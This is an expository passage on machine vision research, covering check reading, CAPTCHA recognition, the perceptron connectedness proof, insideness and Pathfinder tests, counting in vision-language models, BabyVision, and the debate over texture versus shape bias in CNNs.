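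*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* reports that the complete system read 82% of bank checks correctly, rejected 17% because its confidence was too low, and misread 1%. The criterion had been 50% correct with the same 1% of errors. Rejection is useful because a bank can pass a doubtful check to a clerk.

The graph still depends on the program that proposes the cuts. If the true boundary is not among the candidates, no recogniser can restore it. In the Urdu example, where one letter sits on top of another, there is no place to cut. LeCun and colleagues also describe a design that avoids cuts by sweeping the recogniser across every position of the image.

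### What the CAPTCHA tests showed

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people from automated programs, and early ones asked visitors to type a row of distorted characters. In *Computers Beat Humans at Single Character Recognition in Reading Based Human Interaction Proofs*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) compared people with convolutional networks at recognising single characters whose approximate positions were already known. The networks did as well as people or better under all the distortions then in common use. People's remaining advantage in reading CAPTCHAs therefore had to lie mostly in segmentation, which here means finding the individual characters. The experiment supports this conclusion by elimination, because it did not measure segmentation.

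The conclusion also doesn't apply to all writing. In *Recognizing Off-Line Cursive Handwriting*, Yanikoglu and Sandon (1994) tested a program on several hundred joined words by seven writers. It segmented 96% of the words correctly but recognised only 52%. The right word was among its top three choices 70% of the time. The two findings don't contradict each other, because cursive letters vary more in shape than letters in a distorted typeface, and a 1994 recogniser was weaker than one from 2005.

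By 2013 a network could read a number without first splitting it into digits. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a CNN on photographs of house numbers. It took in the whole number and output its length and digits together. It read over 96% of complete numbers correctly on a public set of images, and over 90% on a harder set with tens of millions of labelled numbers. The approach also reached 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of one text CAPTCHA then in use, so distorted text no longer distinguished people from machines. *OrigamiNet* (2020) extended the idea to full pages of text, without using segmented lines, words or characters at any stage of training.

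### Why it worked for writing

Joint learning, which trains separation and recognition together, solved the problem of transcription. Sayre's paradox was no longer an obstacle because a word did not have to be correctly divided into letters before it could be read. A network that outputs "dog" has not necessarily produced a mask for each letter, so someone who wants to know which ink belongs to the "d" may need another method.

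Writing made this unusually easy. The alphabet is small, so a recogniser can score every piece of ink against every possible letter. The alphabet also defines in advance what counts as an object, a question Marr thought had no general answer. Labels are easy to get because anyone who can read can type the text in an image. The task is also fixed, because a check reader has to return an amount but never has to explain who wrote the check or why.

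Order also helps. Because letters mostly follow one another along a line, a program can compare thousands of divisions with a few dozen additions. The patches in the picture of the empty room touched on all sides and lay inside one another, so they had no left-to-right order. Their labels came from a list of six, none of which fitted a reflection on a door frame.

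## Telling inside from outside: connectedness as a test for neural networks

The networks that read whole words never had to work out which ink belonged together. Some questions about a picture require this, such as whether a drawing consists of one line or two, or whether a sheep stands inside a winding fence. A labelling program answers them easily by grouping touching pixels, using a method such as union-find, and checking which group each pixel is in. A machine that adds up evidence from small patches cannot answer them in general. Many neural networks could, but they learn something else from training examples.

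### The limits of adding up evidence

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied machines that decide by weighing evidence. A perceptron has a set of detectors, each of which looks at some of the pixels and outputs 1 or 0. It multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

$$\sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(X)>\theta$$

Here *X* is the image, *φ* is a detector and *w* is its weight. They took the name from Frank Rosenblatt's work. His 1959 machine learned its weights from a teacher who told it which of its distinctions were unacceptable, as Minsky later recalled in *Weighing Evidence*.

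What such a machine can find out depends on what each detector may look at. One natural limit is to give each detector a small patch, no wider than some fixed diameter. This is enough for some properties of a whole picture. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* gives the example of telling line drawings from other pictures. A line drawing has no interior points, so the machine only has to look for one in every small neighbourhood. For connectedness, small patches are not enough, whatever the detectors and weights. Minsky and Papert's proof needs only four figures:

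```
X00              X10              X01              X11
1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1
1 . . . . . 1    . . . . . . 1    1 . . . . . .    . . . . . . .
1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1
. . . . . . .    1 . . . . . .    . . . . . . 1    1 . . . . . 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

Each figure has three bars. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar (0) or the bottom bar (1). The two digits in the figure's name stand for the left and right links. In X00 and X11, both links join the same two bars, so the third bar is separate. X10 and X01 are each a single winding line.

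The designer of the perceptron has to fix the patch diameter first. Whoever draws the figures can then make the bars so long that no patch reaches both ends. Suppose the perceptron is right about the first three figures. Its total for X00 is then at most θ. Going from X00 to X10 moves only the left link, so only detectors near the left end can change their output, and together they must add some amount *a* that lifts the total above θ. Going from X00 to X01 must likewise add an amount *b* at the right end. Both amounts are positive. In X11, the patches at the left end look exactly as they do in X10, and those at the right end look exactly as they do in X01. The total therefore rises by both amounts:

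$$S(X_{11})=S(X_{00})+a+b>\theta$$

The perceptron wrongly classifies X11 as connected. For example, with θ = 0, a total of −1 for X00 and *a* = *b* = 2, both connected figures get a total of 1 and X11 gets 3, so the misclassified figure has the total furthest from the threshold.

Local sums can measure the number of components minus the number of holes in these figures. This equals the number of foreground pixels, minus the number of pairs of pixels that share a side, plus the number of solid 2 by 2 blocks. Each of the four figures has 23 pixels, 22 pairs and no solid blocks, which always gives 1. X00 and X11 have two components and one hole, while the other two have one component and no hole, so the extra component and the extra hole cancel out.

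Minsky and Papert also considered limiting the number of pixels instead of the distance between them. A perceptron has order *k* if each detector depends on at most *k* pixels, which may lie anywhere in the image. With *k* = 2, one detector can cover both links, and a negative weight for "both links are at the bottom" corrects the error above. But connectedness in general has no finite order. For any *k*, there is an image size at which no perceptron of order *k* can correctly classify every figure as connected or not.

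Both theorems concern a single round of adding up. The two-pass labelling program also looks at only a few neighbouring pixels at a time, but it stores labels and uses them later. A network with several layers or repeated steps can also use earlier results, so the theorems don't cover such networks in general. The patch theorem applies to BagNet, a more recent network that adds up class evidence from small patches of a photograph.

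### Two ways to find the inside

Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, tested networks that can get past these limits. Each image contains one closed curve, and the network has to label every other pixel as inside or outside. The curve never crosses or touches itself, and it stays off the edge of the image. This is a question about connectedness, because the outside is the part of the background that reaches the edge of the image. The images have no texture or object category that could give the answer away. There are more than 10⁴⁷ such curves in images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a network can't memorise them. A small example is:

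```
. . . . . . . . .
. 1 1 1 . 1 1 1 .
. 1 . 1 . 1 . 1 .
. 1 . 1 1 1 . 1 .
. 1 . . . . . 1 .
. 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 .
. . . . . . . . .
```

One method is to draw a ray from the pixel to the edge of the image and count how often it crosses the curve. If the count is odd, the pixel is inside. From row 3, column 5, in the notch at the top, a ray to the right crosses the curve at columns 6 and 8, so the pixel is outside. But a ray can also run along the curve without crossing it. From row 4, column 3, the ray meets the bottom of the notch at columns 4 to 6 and then the right wall at column 8. It meets the curve twice, although the pixel is inside. To fix this, we count only the columns where the curve occupies both the ray's row and the row below. Here only column 8 qualifies, so the count is 1 and the pixel is correctly classified as inside.

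A small feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, can carry out this method. Its first layer marks each curve pixel that has another curve pixel directly below it. The next layers add up the marks along the ray with dilated convolutions, whose filters look at pixels spaced apart. With spacings of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, each layer doubles the length of the sum, so six layers cover 64 pixels, enough for an image 42 pixels wide. The last two layers determine whether the count *n* is even. For each even number 2*i*, three hidden units contribute

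$$2\,[n-2i+\tfrac12]_+-4\,[n-2i]_++2\,[n-2i-\tfrac12]_+$$

where the brackets set negative values to zero, as a ReLU does. This equals 1 if *n* is 2*i* and 0 for any other whole number. Adding up the contributions for all even numbers gives 1 for outside and 0 for inside.

The other method is flood filling. It marks the edge of the image as outside and then repeats one step, in which every background pixel next to an outside pixel becomes outside too. In the example, two rounds fill the notch, a third changes nothing, and the nine background pixels that are left are inside. A recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly to its own output, can do this with one unit per pixel:

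$$h^{t+1}=\sigma\left(q\left(\sum_k h_k^t-5X-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

The sum runs over the pixel itself and the four that share a side with it. Each *h* is 1 for a pixel known to be outside and 0 otherwise, and *X* is 1 on the curve. The function *σ* rises from 0 to 1, and a large *q* makes the rise a sharp step. Away from the curve, a single outside neighbour brings the inner bracket to ½, and the pixel is marked as outside. On the curve, the −5 cancels even five outside values, so the filling stops there.

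Villalobos and colleagues also worked out weights for a convolutional LSTM, a common recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from one step to the next. One 3 by 3 filter is enough, whatever the image size. The weights they derived by hand gave 100% accuracy on their test curves, so the networks can represent a complete solution.

### What the networks learned

They then trained networks on examples. Three programs drew curves in images of 42 by 42 pixels. Polar curves join up to 24 points placed around a centre, Spiral curves wind along a path that grows in random segments, and Digs curves are rectangles with up to ten cuts of random width and depth. Each set had 95,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing the settings and 10,000 for testing. An image counted as correct only if the network labelled every pixel correctly.

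The single-layer convolutional LSTM and a ray network with one filter as wide as the image did badly even on Polar curves like those they had trained on. They did just as badly on the training images. Weights that solve the task exist for both designs, but training did not find them.

Five other networks got about 99% of new images right when the curves came from the family they had trained on. The table shows the percentage of images from other families that they got right to the last pixel. U-Net is widely used for medical images. The two-layer LSTM started either with the edge of the image marked as outside or without this hint.

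| Network | Polar to Spiral | Polar to Digs | Spiral to Polar | Spiral to Digs | Both to Digs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated convolutions | 18 | 16 | 4.6 | 0.88 | 8.7 |
| Ordinary convolutions | 24 | 18 | 3.1 | 0.69 | 11 |
| U-Net | 0.56 | 32 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Two-layer LSTM, with hint | 30 | 23 | 14 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Two-layer LSTM, no hint | 31 | 58 | 56 | 14 | 28 |

The score is strict, so a network can get most of an image's pixels right and still fail it. Even so, a network that had learned either method would score close to 100 in every column. More varied training did not always help. Four of the five networks scored lower on Digs after training on Polar and Spiral together than after training on Polar alone.

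A small receptive field is unlikely to be the cause. The network with ordinary convolutions had 25 layers, so each unit could receive signals from more than 20 pixels away in every direction, enough to reach the nearest edge from anywhere in the image. Pretraining on photographs didn't help much. After further training on the Polar and Spiral sets, DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network pretrained on photographs, got 37% of the images in those sets right and 2% of the Digs images.

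Villalobos and colleagues looked at which images activated individual units most strongly. In the dilated network, some early units appeared to respond to parallel lines close together, and a later one to the space in the middle of a spiral. These features are shortcuts, because they coincide with the inside of a curve in one family of curves but not in another. The two-layer LSTM spread the outside region inwards from the edge of the image, but it also spread from the curve in both directions, so it had not learned to stop at the curve.

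A low score alone doesn't identify the cause. A perceptron with small patches cannot represent the solution, so it needs a different design. The single-layer LSTM can represent it but could not fit its training images, which suggests that the training procedure is at fault. The networks in the table fitted their training images almost perfectly but still learned the wrong rule. A developer who tested them only on more curves of the same kind would have thought the problem solved.

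### Learning from small images

Flood filling needs many steps in a large image, but training a recurrent network over many steps is difficult. The training procedure measures the error only after the last step and has to trace it back through all the earlier ones. Villalobos and colleagues therefore trained the network on small images, where a few steps are enough, and ran it for more steps on large ones.

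They used random walks to draw a fourth family of curves for training, in seven image sizes from 8 by 8 to 42 by 42 pixels, and tested the trained networks on the original Polar, Spiral and Digs images. The two-layer LSTM did best after training on images of 18 by 18 pixels, and a simpler recurrent network did best after training on 14 by 14. Each got at least 80% of the images right in all three families, though it had not trained on any of them. When the LSTM trained on large random-walk images instead, it got less than 40% right on Spiral and Digs.

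The number of steps probably explains the difference. With the image size held constant, both networks did well after training with few steps and failed after training with many. The LSTM's output over time also looked like flood filling, with the outside region spreading inwards and stopping at the curve. The style of the curves doesn't explain the difference, because the same program produced them in both cases.

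In another experiment, the researchers gave the simpler network the correct result of every flood-filling step. It then needed fewer than 1,000 examples to get over 99% of the images right in any family, although only about 40% of its random starting points led to error-free training. This shows that the rule is easy to learn once someone has broken the task into steps, but breaking it up requires knowing the algorithm in advance. They found no comparable remedy for feedforward networks, and it is still unknown whether some change in training would lead those networks to learn the ray method.

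Flood filling advances one pixel per step, so it needs many steps to fill a long, winding corridor. Villalobos and colleagues point to evidence that people use a similar but faster process, which spreads quickly through wide areas and slows down in narrow ones. Flood filling is also brittle in the same way as connected components. If noise erases one pixel from the bottom wall of the curve drawn above, the fill enters through the gap and labels all nine inside pixels as outside. A person would probably still see a closed shape with a small gap. Outlines in photographs often have gaps, so learning the exact rule would not be enough to segment photographs.

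### Pathfinder

A related test, Pathfinder, does include gaps. Each image shows two dots among several curves made of short dashes, and the network has to decide whether the dots lie on the same curve. A labelling program wouldn't help here, because every dash is a separate component.

Drew Linsley and colleagues introduced the test in 2018, together with a recurrent network whose units exchange signals with their neighbours in the same layer. A single layer of this network could follow long curves that were hard for much deeper feedforward networks. The network spreads information along the figure in small steps, as flood filling does.

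Later work overturned some of the early failures. Long Range Arena, a set of tests released in 2020, included Pathfinder images fed to Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, as one long row of pixels. None did better than guessing on images of 128 by 128 pixels. In 2021, a network called S4, which carries a running summary along the row, scored well above chance on this version. Two years later, researchers found that ordinary Transformers could match S4 on these tests if they first learned to fill in missing pixels in the same images. The 2020 failure was therefore evidence about training from random weights, not about what a Transformer can represent.

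### Counting stones on a Go board

Vision-language models, which train on images and text and can answer questions about a picture, raise the same issue. Such a model may register every object in an image and still answer with the wrong number. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where the count goes wrong.

In one experiment, a small model counted the black stones in pictures of Go boards. The number of white stones varied, so the model could not find the answer by measuring how full the board was. In training, it counted characters in text up to 99 but stones only up to 49. It had therefore learned the word for 75 but had never seen a picture with 75 black stones.

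The model was always right up to 49 stones and always wrong from 50 on, although it still counted text perfectly up to 99. Its wrong answers were often 49, a small number such as 5 or 6, or nothing at all.

To test whether information about the stones was lost inside the network, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values. For each point on the board, the probe used those values to predict whether a black stone was there. It was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, but the number of stones it found was essentially correct up to 120. The model also relied on these values. When they masked one to five of the stones the probe had found, on boards within the training range, the model's answer fell by exactly that number.

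The probe shows that the positions of the stones were still available, which rules out the explanation that the model could not tell them apart. It doesn't show that the model had a total, because the experimenters added up the probe's decisions themselves, and adding up is most of counting. The images also made the stones easy to locate, because each stone filled exactly one of the squares into which the model divides a picture.

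A comparison task gives better evidence that the model had some information about the total. Its input was a board and a list of characters, and it had to classify whether the two numbers matched. With 50 to 99 stones it was right more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. From 100 on, it did no better than guessing. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model handles quantities in pictures and in text separately and fails to connect them. Consistent with this, the parts of the network that mattered most for counting stones and for counting characters did not overlap in 74% of cases. A simpler factor may also have contributed, since every picture in training had an answer of 49 or less, and a model can learn that limit as a rule about pictures.

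The limit of 49 applies only to this small model and the training its makers gave it. They also tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a large model trained by others, on boards of 6 by 6 points with up to 20 stones. Its accuracy fell once there were more than about five stones and was close to zero at 15, while a probe on its image encoder was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The pattern is similar, but the cause may differ, because nobody withheld pictures of more than five objects from this model. Its failure therefore isn't simply due to numbers beyond its training range. A short program that checked each point of the board for a black stone would make no mistakes.

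### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, collected 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Of the models they tested in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best with 49.7%. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Several of the 22 types of question depend on following a line or grouping what belongs together:

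| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the Lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Metro Map | 91.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Lines Observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Count Clusters | 88.9 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.2 beat Gemini only on Connect the Lines, but the question types average fewer than 18 questions each, so a few answers can change a score substantially. The gap between the models and the adults is too large to explain this way. The comparison with children, which gave the test its name, is less reliable. Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds, but the children answered only 20 questions and all came from a single school population.

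In one question, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. In its written reasoning, Gemini follows a line to a crossing, continues along the wrong line and swaps two of the bins. Chen and colleagues think such errors occur because the model has to turn a continuous curve into a series of verbal instructions and loses track of it where lines cross. That is plausible, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and they did not examine the model's internal values as Pang and colleagues did.

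They also gave adapted versions of 280 questions to image generators, which could draw the solution instead of describing it. All three generators scored 0% on Maze and Connect the Lines. If putting the path into words were the main obstacle, drawing it should have helped at least a little. However, the generators were different models and were scored differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

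Developers have since released newer models, including Qwen's Qwen3.8-27B, so the 49.7% describes the systems of that time, not a limit of the approach. Comparisons with newer scores need to state whether the model could run code. A model with a code interpreter could in principle run a flood-fill program on the maze, and a correct answer would then be weak evidence that the network itself can follow a path. Only a record of the code it ran could show whether the network or the program had solved the maze.

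## A cat with elephant skin: texture and shape in recognition

The mazes and closed curves in the connectedness tests have no surface texture, so a network can use only their lines. A photograph of an elephant shows grey, wrinkled skin as well as an outline, and a network that is bad at following outlines may still name the animal from a patch of that skin. Shape and texture normally indicate the same category, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

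### Making the images

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They added 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so the bottle texture, for example, was a picture full of bottles. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

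A style-transfer program, using a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016, then combined an object with a texture. The program passes an image through a trained CNN and describes its texture by how strongly each pair of feature maps responds in the same places:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Here *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the response of filter *i* at position *p*. Because the sum runs over all positions, *G* records which local patterns occur together but not where they are. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its *G* is close to the elephant skin's. At the same time, it keeps the image's deeper feature maps, which preserve positions, close to the cat's. The result has the outline and face of a cat, with elephant wrinkles all over the picture.

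ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, classified the photograph of the skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence and the photograph of the cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1%. It classified the combined image as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Its next two highest-scoring labels were "indri", a kind of lemur, and "black swan".

### What people and networks answered

The full test had 1,280 such images, and ten people took it. For each image, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds and then the image for 200 milliseconds. Visual noise then appeared for 200 milliseconds, to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with a single pass through a network fairer. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked which object they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer.

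The usual score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

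The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their own ResNet-50's answers matched the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. About 40% of its answers therefore matched neither.

### Training on painted photographs

If training on ImageNet encourages a network to use texture, training on images with misleading textures should make it rely on texture less. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A lemur might have the brushwork of a landscape painting but keep roughly the same outline. They had made the test images with a different style-transfer method, so the network couldn't do well on them merely by getting used to one technique.

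A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the originals. When it was tested on ordinary photographs, the right category was among its five best guesses 82.6% of the time. For a network trained on ordinary photographs and tested on stylised ones, the figure was only 16.4%.

They also reported that shape-based networks were more robust, but their figures only partly support this. On a standard test with 15 kinds of noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage, the ordinary network had an error score of 76.7 (lower is better). Training on both ordinary and stylised pictures reduced this to 69.3, but the network trained only on stylised pictures scored 77.3, despite its shape bias of 81%. Mixed training also improved an object detector built on the network, while training only on stylised pictures did not. The benefit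 seems to come at least as much from more varied training pictures as from a preference for shape.

### Silhouettes, glass figurines and small patches

In 2018, Baker, Lu and colleagues set shape against texture without using style transfer. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, they filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object and showed them to VGG-19, a deeper variant of VGG-16. The network's top prediction matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. Shape seemed to help a little with man-made objects but hardly at all with animals.

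Baker and colleagues also tested glass figurines, which keep an object's shape but not its usual surface. The networks could not classify these or outline drawings, but they classified some solid black silhouettes correctly. In a final experiment, the researchers disrupted the overall shape of objects while preserving local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead changed small details of the contour, people had no difficulty, but the networks stopped giving correct answers.

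These results suggest that the networks rely more on small pieces of shape, such as the angle between two nearby edges, than on texture. The results come from AlexNet and VGG-19, so they don't establish that deeper networks also lack access to overall shape.

How far can a network get with small pieces alone? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one that has nothing else. BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters, so that no unit sees more than a small patch of the image. The network computes features *f* for each patch *x*ₚ, turns them into evidence for each category *k* with weights *w*ₖ, and averages over all *N* patches:

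$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_k\cdot f(x_p)$$

With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the network's five best guesses included the right category 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet's. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, this rose to 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The arrangement of the patches doesn't affect BagNet's score because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a wheel gives 3 units of evidence for "bicycle", a frame or a saddle gives 2, and an empty patch gives 0. A real bicycle made up of two wheels, a frame, a saddle and an empty patch would average 2. Five separate wheels would average 3, so BagNet would give them a higher score for "bicycle" than the real one.

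BagNet's success means that a network can classify most ImageNet pictures without using the arrangement of their parts, but other networks might still use it. Brendel and Bethge tested whether they do by masking parts of a picture, first one at a time and then together. In BagNet, the effects of masking well-separated parts add up. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but the parts interacted more strongly in deeper networks. VGG-16 was also 79.4% accurate on pictures scrambled into textures, compared with 90.1% on the originals. ResNets resemble BagNet less closely than VGG-16 does.

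BagNet used small shapes as well as texture. It recognised flamingos largely by their beaks, and grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck.

### Three objections to the conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues against the usual conclusion from the conflict images, on the grounds that the supposed texture also contains colour and pieces of shape. In one image, a boat has the texture of chairs, and parts of the chairs' outlines are still visible. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised those parts.

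Another objection is that style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, including the background, which favours the texture in any network that adds up local evidence. For example, an object might cover 25 positions in a grid of 49, with 16 on its outline and 9 inside. If each position with the texture gives 1 unit of evidence for the texture category, and each position on the outline gives 2 units for the shape category, the texture wins by 49 to 32. If the texture covers only the object, the shape wins by 32 to 25 in the same network.

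The existing evidence fits this objection. When Baker and colleagues confined the texture to the object, the networks showed no clear preference for shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues also found a weaker texture bias in a similar control experiment with filled silhouettes.

The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to look for outlines. The group that had to ignore shape used the same icons, so its results don't settle this. But the icons can hardly explain the whole difference between 95.9% and 22.1%, since a person who saw the image as an elephant could easily have clicked on the elephant icon.

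*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem with how the networks' answers are counted. When the ImageNet-trained CNNs tested in the paper could choose among all categories, they identified the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When the choice was restricted to a preselected set, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias computed from these averages rises from 16% to 40%, although the networks are the same. They still favour the texture category, but how strongly depends on the scoring method.

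### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, at 224 by 224 pixels. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar brightness or colour. This smooths fur but largely preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

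Twenty people took the same test. They saw each image in only one version and chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons, with an extra button for unclear images. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that people and networks kept:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
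| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The first four networks are convolutional. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to exchange information between the patches. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions.

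Shuffling the tiles on the 6 by 6 grid reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 with basic training by almost three quarters. A network that relied mainly on texture should have lost little, because shuffling leaves the surface inside each tile untouched. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence considerably.

The result doesn't carry over to every kind of image. ResNet-50 depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. A field or a residential area has no characteristic outline from above, so one would expect a network that uses whatever cues the data contain to depend on texture there.

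### How well the reply holds up

Burgert and colleagues chose most of their photographs by taking those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. In such pictures, coat, outline and colour probably all clearly indicate the same animal, so removing one of them does less harm than it would in an average photograph. The 80% without texture may therefore be too high. The 28% is harder to explain this way, because easy pictures should have helped ResNet-50 in every condition. Burgert and colleagues found the same pattern on five standard collections of photographs, including flowers and pets, so the selection is unlikely to be the main cause.

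A more serious problem is that the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, with nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. Comparing 80% with 28% therefore means comparing the effect of removing about half the texture with that of removing most of the shape. The figures show that ResNet-50 is very sensitive to this kind of shuffling, but not that it depends several times as much on shape as on texture.

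Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. On the 6 by 6 grid, fewer than 3% of 33 by 33 pixel windows lie entirely inside one tile, compared with about 44% on the 3 by 3 grid. Nearly every patch of this size would therefore contain a seam, and a network that used only such patches might lose accuracy even if it relied on texture. Shuffling pictures of pure elephant skin would be a useful control, because any loss of accuracy there would come from the seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments can introduce artifacts. They also note that modern training sometimes includes similar damage, such as blanked-out squares, so part of the improvement from 28% to 62% may come from familiarity with such damage.

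The tile size also decides what counts as local shape. A beak that fits inside a 37-pixel tile survives the shuffling unless a cut runs through it, but a larger one doesn't. The original study counted even whole objects as texture, since its bottle texture consisted of whole bottles. A network that recognises the neck of a bottle in that texture counts as biased towards texture in the original study and as relying on local shape in the other. Much of the disagreement is about the boundary between texture and local shape. The substantive difference is over surface patterns without distinctive parts, where the 2025 results do weaken the original claim.

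Kim and colleagues support this with a new set of 6,000 images that show shape and texture separately. A network scored 1 when the correct category ranked first among all its guesses, ½ when it ranked second, ⅓ when it ranked third, and so on. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. People also agreed much more about which textures they saw. However, the researchers had chosen ten categories for their distinctive shapes and ten for their distinctive textures, and made sure that networks could recognise both, which partly explains the score near 0.5.

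### Architecture or training

Hermann and colleagues found that CNNs learned to classify by shape at least as accurately as by texture when the labels required it. The test images were large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so both cues were letters at different sizes. Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning shape, and the researchers looked for the cause of the texture bias in ImageNet training.

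One part of that training is random cropping. The program shows the network a random piece of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, to add variety. A small crop of an elephant may contain plenty of skin but hardly any outline. With crops from the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the training pictures had a larger combined effect (all figures are percentages, and each row adds to the one before):

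| Training of ResNet-50 | Chose shape | Chose texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| With more frequent distortion and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The number of shape answers more than tripled, so the shape bias didn't rise only because the network became worse at recognising texture. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, so a developer who cares only about that score has a reason to keep the texture bias.

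Changing the architecture had much less effect. When Hermann and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 and a version with local attention in place of convolution the same training, the shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. They also trained a linear probe on an ordinary ResNet-50, and it identified the shape category of conflict images 66% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. The network contained much of the information about shape but used little of it in its final classification. However, the probe may have relied on fragments of outline, so this result doesn't show that the network represented whole shapes.

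In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the recognition of whole shapes more directly. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets a point only if it names both correctly. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time, and BagNet scored close to that. Stylised training greatly raises the shape bias but had little or no effect on this score, so a preference for shape over texture is different from the ability to recognise an arrangement of parts.

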